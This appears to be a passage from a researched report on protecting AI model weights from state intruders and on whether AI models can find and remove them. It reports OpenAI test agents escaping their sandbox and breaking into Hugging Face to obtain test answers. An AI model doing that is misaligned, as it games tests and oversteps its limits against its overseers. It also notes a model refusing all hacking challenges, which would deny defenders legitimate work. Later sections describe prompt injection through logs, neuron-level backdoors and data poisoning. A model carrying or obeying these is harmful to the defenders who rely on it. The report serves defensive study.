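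There seems to be no published independent rating of any AI company on this scale, but Anthropic's own promises allow a rough comparison. In May 2025 Anthropic activated protections it calls ASL-3, partly to prevent theft of model weights. Its policy covered threats from criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who attack many targets at once, but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", as the critical essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out. This coverage is close to RAND's level 3. The excluded insiders include the kind of spy Coxon describes, who works for a state from inside the company.

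The essay argues that Anthropic probably falls short even of its own standard, because its promise to withstand corporate spies must also cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose computers it uses. That argument depends on how broadly the promise is read, and the essay does not claim that any of these companies has tried to steal weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it still aimed to be highly protected against most attackers but could not guarantee any particular level of protection in the future.

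RAND's levels measure how hard it is to steal the weights, and a company can reach a higher level without checking for earlier intruders. A company that was at level 2 in 2024 and reached level 4 in 2026 may still have an intruder from 2024. The new protections could make that intruder's work harder, but the company may have built them using accounts or machines the intruder already controlled.

### What the companies have changed

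*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published in November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with tented areas and turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its most advanced AI group works. Anthropic's searches for hidden devices are older and date from an October 2024 policy, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

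Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit employees and how recruited employees tend to behave, so they can help with people already on the payroll. Stricter background checks on applicants come too late for anyone hired during the years of fast growth. The value of hiring former officers depends on whether the companies let them see enough records and act on suspicions about senior researchers, which outsiders cannot judge.

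Anthropic's largest known effort began in early April 2026, around the announcement of Mythos Preview. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff now used so many AI agents that ordinary access controls no longer worked well.

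Several of the changes would hamper an intruder who was already inside. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to the systems that hold weights, so fewer stolen passwords would give access to them. Its internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder to move between them. It also retired old systems, which may have removed footholds nobody knew about. Anthropic does not say whether the effort included a search for earlier intruders.

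The next security deadlines in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, are in 2027. By January, Anthropic plans to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and by its own models. By July, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which it keeps mostly confidential to avoid helping attackers. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

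### Moving the weights to a new system

Telephone companies had to look for Salt Typhoon on tens of thousands of machines while keeping the service running. An AI company cares most about a small number of files, and it can move them to a newly built system without first cleaning the old one. No AI company appears to have published a procedure for this, but CISA's SolarWinds guidance suggests what the steps would be.

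1. A small group plans the move on computers and phones that have never been connected to the company's network, since an intruder may be reading staff email.
2. The group lists every copy of the weights, including backups, the versions that a training run saves along the way, and copies on the servers that answer customers.
3. Engineers build the new store from separately ordered equipment with firmware from a trusted source. It gets its own login system, and no administrator of the old network has an account there.
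4. They rebuild the software that runs the model from source code they have reviewed, because a back door in that software would move along with it. The weights are only numbers and cannot run as a program if the company stores them in a safe file format.
5. They copy the weights across and check that the copy matches the original. A match cannot show that nobody had tampered with the model itself beforehand.
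6. They create new keys and passwords for everything that connects to the store, then delete the old copies.

After such a move, an intruder on the office network would have to break in again to reach the weights. The company would also avoid the shutdown that CISA required of agencies, because the old system could keep running until the new one was ready.

A telephone company's call records and wiretap systems will be just as sensitive next year, but an AI company replaces its best model every few months. Even if a spy copied the current weights, the company could train the next model in the new environment and keep that one safe. The stolen model would remain dangerous, but it would become steadily less useful for catching up.

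The plan gets much harder once the model has customers. To answer their requests, the company must load the weights onto the servers that run the model, and Anthropic gets much of its computing power from other companies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom among Anthropic's infrastructure providers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, with full capacity expected in December 2026. Anthropic can build a clean store, but it cannot search these companies' networks for intruders or rebuild their login systems. Volexity's client faced a smaller version of this problem when Volexity found BRICKSTORM on the firewall of the client's IT provider.

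The servers are also a concern because cloud providers rent the same hardware to one customer after another. Providers wipe machines between customers, but an implant in the firmware might survive. Encrypting the weights until they reach the chip would reduce the risk from a tampered server, though the chip and its firmware would still have to be trustworthy.

Bloomberg's *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO* reports an investigation into a woman who had an affair with the former chief executive of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. He denies wrongdoing. The public part of the case concerns illegal access to chips and does not suggest tampering.

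Fast hiring makes it harder to keep a new system free of intruders, since each new engineer who needs access is another person to vet. Researchers also want to change models and run experiments freely, and limiting access to a few people slows them down.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported building a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security, including some preparation for a network with no outside connection. Most of the effort went into testing how much such a system would reduce productivity, and Anthropic had not built the matching physical protections. In May, after its first discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It now plans to run some models for customers in isolated environments "in the near future", so it seems more confident about that than about isolating its research.

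For a company, setting up a new weight store may be much easier than fully evicting an intruder, and it would protect the one asset that a thief could use immediately. The office network would remain open to the intruder, though. Cathedral never reached the weights but did reach messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An AI company can also slow down a theft without finding the intruder or moving anything, by limiting the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Customers mostly receive text, which is tiny compared with the weights, so a low limit can leave normal service almost unaffected.

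Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the machines can send out at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying all the weights would take about 231 days. The same limit would still let through about 25,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes each.

| Speed available to the thief | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days |
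| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years |

An intruder who stayed as long as the average BRICKSTORM intruder could still finish copying the model, which would take 231 days. But it would have to use the whole limit day and night, which would leave no room for customers' answers and should be easy to notice. If it used only a tenth of the limit to avoid attention, it would need more than six years. AISI found that Chinese open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which is slightly less than 231 days. If that lag held, by the time the thief finished, the stolen model might be no better at hacking than one it could download for free.

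A thief can shorten the time in several ways. If the company runs the model on 100 groups of servers, each with its own limit, an intruder in all of them could take a different part of the file from each and finish in 2.3 days. The company therefore has to count outgoing data across all its servers, including those at cloud providers. An intruder might also shrink the file before sending it. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size and shortens the theft to 58 days, though the model loses some quality. A thief inside the building could carry out the whole file on a pocket-sized disk.

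The limit also has to hold against an intruder with administrator rights, who could change it if it were a setting on a server. A separate device that nobody can reconfigure from inside the network is safer, and a physically slow connection is safer still, because an intruder can't speed it up with a stolen password.

Anthropic introduced early limits of this kind in 2025. It has since set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so data can leave only by routes staff have approved. Those routes include answers to customers, and an intruder could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a given set of weights. It developed the prototype to protect the integrity of its answers, but smuggled data would probably fail the check.

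Limits on outgoing data protect model weights only because the weights are so large. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. With outgoing data limited to 100 kilobytes a second, a 10-kilobyte file would still leave in a tenth of a second, and an employee could memorise the important lines.

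## Can a stronger model find and remove an intruder?

Limits on outgoing data can protect model weights even when nobody has found the intruder. A company with a stronger model than its attackers have might hope to use it to find the intruder instead. The model could read every login record, check every router's settings and take apart every suspicious program, which is more work than any security team has time for. If models do this well, a lead also helps against intruders who are already inside, and this report's argument is much weaker.

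So far, there is only partial evidence that a stronger model can find and remove an intruder. In published tests, models answer questions about a known intrusion well but are poor at finding one in a large set of records without a starting point. Removal also depends on things a model cannot provide, such as logs that the owner has deleted and permission to switch systems off.

As far as the public record shows, no AI model discovered any of the state intruders described so far. The closest reports describe other kinds of discovery. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Russia-linked group, apparently Midnight Blizzard, had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 organisations (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using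 Claude in hacking operations*). Anthropic caught the group through its use of Claude, not by searching the victims' networks, and would have seen nothing if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Detecting an intruder without a starting point

Threat hunting begins without an alarm, so the searcher has to decide where to look. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested models on this task in 26 simulated campaigns built from recordings of 105 real attack procedures. In each campaign, the model searched a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and had to submit the exact times of the malicious events. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds that the model got a briefing on the threat and could query the database 50 times.

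Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five models, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attack step, such as stealing passwords or copying data out. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells security products that use AI and gains if models fail without those products. In its press release, Simbian gives a much higher figure for the same model, saying that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per category. The two figures are probably compatible, because an average over categories gives a category with two events as much weight as one with thousands.

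Neither number is enough to tell whether the model would have caught the intruder. A hunter needs only one good lead, so finding 3.8% of several hundred events could be enough if the model also flags few harmless events. The 50-query limit is also tight, and a well-funded defender could let the model search for days. But the correct answers came from a public collection of detection rules, so ordinary software applying those rules could already find these events. The test does not measure whether a model would notice an intruder whose behaviour matches no known rule, which is what a defender would most want the model to do.

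Models from 2025 also raised too many false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), from two US universities and Google, tested five models on 51 short extracts from system logs for which the answers were already known. Some of the extracts came from an exercise by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The table gives the two largest models' results on those extracts.

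| Task | GPT-5: found | GPT-5: false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Pro: found | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an alert is real | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 harmless pieces of log | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 |
| Find persistence | 3 of 4 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 34 |
| Find spread to other machines | 1 of 19 | 3 | 6 of 19 | 33 |
| Find theft of data | 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 22 |

The three false alarms in the persistence task came from 64,234 log lines, which cover only about eight minutes of activity. At that rate, one machine would produce about 540 false alarms a day. The real rate would probably be lower, since Anand and colleagues deliberately included harmless activity that had already fooled another detector. Newer models may also raise fewer false alarms.

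Smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones from the same companies, so a lead in general ability may not bring an equal lead in hunting. No public test of unguided hunting appears to cover Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so the tests don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Why false alarms matter so much

In a hypothetical telephone company with 30,000 machines, an intruder has compromised five. A model that examines every machine once and flags 95% of the compromised ones would catch 4.75 of the five on average. How useful the result is to the company depends on how often the model wrongly flags clean machines.

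| Clean machines wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3 | 61% |

At 1%, staff must check about 305 alarms to find the five real ones. If each takes half a day, that is about 150 days of work for one person, who may stop looking carefully after the first fifty false alarms.

A stronger model could help a great deal by investigating its own alarms. If it checked each flagged machine again with the same error rates, and its mistakes the second time were independent of the first, about 60% of the remaining alarms would be real. That independence is doubtful, because an unusual but legitimate backup program could trigger a false alarm both times, and an intruder using an administrator's normal tools could look innocent both times.

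A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret. *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) reports Simbian's claim that its own product reaches 95% accuracy in customers' networks. In the invented example, a tool that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.98% of the machines.

However accurate the model is, it can search only the records the company has kept. Anthropic advises defenders to keep comprehensive logs, which a company can do before it has access to a stronger model.

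### Taking apart suspicious files

When a search finds an unfamiliar program, someone has to decide whether it is malicious. Experts do this by reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program was written to do. This can take a long time for a difficult file. Microsoft's Project Ire combines language models with the tools that human analysts use (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It reconstructs the program's structure, examines the important functions one by one and records the evidence for each claim. A separate tool then checks the system's report against that evidence.

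Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests that the company ran itself. On a public collection of Windows drivers (programs that let the system control hardware), Project Ire found 83% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify. Project Ire found only 26% of the malware in that test and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files.

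In the harder test, 89% of the files that Ire flagged were malicious, but this figure depends on the mix of files. Together, the three percentages imply that roughly 55% of the test files were malware, which is plausible for files that had already aroused suspicion. On a company's ordinary machines, the share would be tiny. If one file in a thousand were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in a hundred flagged files would be malware. Ire is therefore much more useful for judging files that something else has singled out than for examining every file a company owns.

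Microsoft also says that Ire was the first analyst at the company, human or machine, to build a case against one sample from an advanced hacking group that was strong enough to justify blocking it automatically. This shows that such a system can recognise a state-level tool when given the file, but Volt Typhoon leaves few files to examine.

The models behind these results are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better. Microsoft's later page, *Project Ire*, still cites the driver results and says the system will become part of Microsoft's Defender security product. There seems to be no public measurement of how well models find firmware implants.

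### Mapping everything the intruder holds

Models do much better once an investigator knows there is an intruder and can ask specific questions. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tested them on questions about attacks recorded in 57 tables of Microsoft security logs, and the best model at the time scored 0.606 out of 1. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a different set of 31 questions about two staged attacks, a website defacement and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, for about $29 in fees.

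The score overstates how well the model would do in a real case. The questions and logs have been public since 2017, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer many of the questions without the logs, presumably because the answers were in their training data. The model was also given the questions, which a real investigator has to work out, and for 23 of the 31 it received the relevant findings from earlier ones.

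Extra computing power helped less with investigation than with attack. Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending limit for one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from $2.10 to $4.20 per investigation question, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On a set of hacking challenges, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted the same model's score from 76.1% to 86.4%. The budgets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that defenders cannot get much better investigations just by spending more on each one.

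The Hugging Face break-in is an example of mapping an intrusion on a large scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruders' actions over five days, using its own logs and others recovered from an outside machine the agents had taken over. A separate threat intelligence team found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files.

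According to *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai for forensic analysis and repairs after finding that it could not rely on an American one. One reason may be that strong American models refuse some security work. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking challenge and 5 of 93 attempts at the investigation questions. Forensic work can involve the same attack code as the hacking challenges. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* announced two levels of access for approved defenders, which should help those who get approval before they need it.

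To evict an intruder, the defender has to find every foothold. In a second invented example, an intruder has 10 footholds in a network, and the model has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In roughly two cases out of three, the defender would miss at least one foothold and the intruder could return. If the model had a 99% chance of finding each foothold, its chance of finding them all would be 90%. At 80%, about the rate that the better models reached on persistence in some of Anand and colleagues' small tests, it would be 11%.

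If footholds were independent, a modest improvement in finding each one would greatly improve the chance of complete eviction, which favours stronger models. But real footholds are not independent. Suppose nine of the ten are on servers with good logs, where the model always finds them, and the tenth is on a firewall that keeps no logs, where it never does. The model still finds 90% of the footholds, but its chance of finding all ten is zero. A copy of the firewall's memory might reveal the tenth foothold, but a better model alone would not.

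The defender can also reduce the number of footholds the model has to find. If five of the 10 are stolen passwords and the company replaces every password, the model has to find only the other five. If it has a 90% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all five is 59%, compared with 35% for all 10. Using the model and replacing every password therefore works better than doing either alone.

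### Removing what the search has found

A model can make planning the removal much faster. It could trace which programs use each password, draft the replacement settings for thousands of routers and put the steps in the right order. It can also write rules for detecting the same intruder elsewhere. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that turns published threat reports into candidate detection rules, with 92% precision (few candidates were wrong) and 98% recall (few were missing).

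The defender then needs permission to use the results. In *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, a blog post on security in government, Saxton (2026) complains that a new detection rule takes weeks to go live because a board has to approve it, and contrasts this with an attack in which the intruder went from a stolen login token to full control in about three hours. Such boards exist because a bad rule can block legitimate work across a whole department. An organisation could still agree in advance which changes its security staff may make immediately.

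Delay does more harm when attackers also use models. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, the Russia-linked group's agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware, and each time one did, they altered and rebuilt the malware without human help. In 2023 the Barracuda intruders took about a day to rewrite their tools. A detection rule that takes weeks to approve may match only a version that the intruder no longer uses.

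A model cannot carry out the parts of CISA's SolarWinds procedure that need a manager's authority or someone on site. But it could shorten the shutdown if it identified the compromised machines reliably enough for the rest of the network to keep running.

A company might let the model make the changes itself, as this would be the fastest way to act everywhere at once. The model would then need administrator rights on every system, and its mistakes could cause the outage the company wanted to avoid. An intruder who gained control of the model would have those rights too.

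### Verifying that the intruder has gone

After defenders remove an intruder, the model can keep examining every administrator login and new startup instruction, a level of detail that no team of people could keep up for months. By reading the server's files, it might also have found the copy of BRICKSTORM that was programmed to stay silent for months.

A search that finds nothing is good evidence that no intruder is present only if it would probably have found one. The company can measure this by having trusted staff plant harmless test footholds, such as an extra login key or an unexplained remote-access program, without telling the people who run the search. Some footholds should be on firewalls and other appliances. If the model finds all of 30 planted footholds, its detection rate is probably above 90%, because a model with a rate of 90% would find all 30 only about 4% of the time. The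 result covers only tricks the staff thought of, and a state intruder may know others.

The model also needs a reliable baseline for comparison. The company's records of normal administration may include the intruder's activity, as in the SolarWinds case. A backup from before the break-in would avoid this problem, but the company may not have one.

### Whether the defender can trust the searching model

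The intruder may be able to interfere with the model that is looking for it. The simplest way is to change what the model reads. Volt Typhoon, for example, has erased and altered logs. The intruder could also try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a file name or log entry in the hope that the model follows it. Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to mislead the model, so their detection rates may overstate how often a model would find an intruder who expects to face one. Immediately copying each log entry to a system where nobody can edit it would stop the intruder from erasing it later, but not from adding misleading entries.

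An intruder with deeper access could alter the model itself. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that carry out its calculations. The altered model behaved normally until a chosen piece of text, such as a date or a server name, appeared in the material it was reading. It then produced a command the attacker had chosen. On tasks without that text, altered versions of one model completed 42% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 47% for the original, a difference that would be hard to notice without the original for comparison.

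The danger is greater for a model that hunts intruders, because it reads logs and an intruder can often put text of its choice into them. Zeng and colleagues mainly measured whether the model would predict the planted command in recorded sessions, so they did not show a complete attack on a working system. No public report describes anyone using this method against a defender.

Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 217 models, 114 of which they had altered. In each session, the auditor could examine and run one model for up to two hours, without an unaltered version for comparison. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced the work on 10 November and emphasised that AI agents can detect such changes.

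| Auditor | Models | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra almost never raised a false alarm, but it never cleared a model. Opus 5.5 cleared some models, but a third of those were altered. A defender could act on a warning from either auditor, but neither could give much reassurance that a model was unaltered.

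Zeng and colleagues then built a simple statistical detector, based partly on clues the AI auditors had used. It measures features such as unusually large weights in the part of the model where the changes were. On models held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 altered ones and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the altered models were made with one method from the same three original models, so the detector may do worse against an attacker who uses another method or has read the paper.

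An attacker might also tamper with the training data instead of the finished weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider this the most important route. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Training spreads such a behaviour through the model, so a detector that looks for a few unusual neurons would probably miss it.

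Finding an intruder is easier for most organisations than for an AI company. If a telephone company uses a model that runs on the developer's computers, an intruder in the telephone network can feed the model misleading logs but cannot change its weights. An AI company searching its own network may be using a model stored on that same network, so an intruder there might be able to change the weights as well.

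The company can detect later changes to the weights by signing them digitally as soon as training ends and checking the signature each time it loads the model. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of this kind, but they note that a signature shows who signed a model and whether it has changed since, not whether it is safe. If the intruder was there before the signing, the company may have signed an altered model. The intruder may also have stolen the company's signing key, as Storm-0558 stole a signing key from Microsoft.

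Banerjee and Aarne argue that a company may never be certain that its model is untampered, so it should also monitor what the model does and block harmful actions. For a threat hunt, the company could give the model copies of the logs on a separate machine and no power to change anything. A tampered model could then do little damage, but it could still leave the intruder out of its findings. Running a second model from a different developer on the same logs would make it less likely that the intruder stays hidden this way, because the intruder would need to have tampered with both models.
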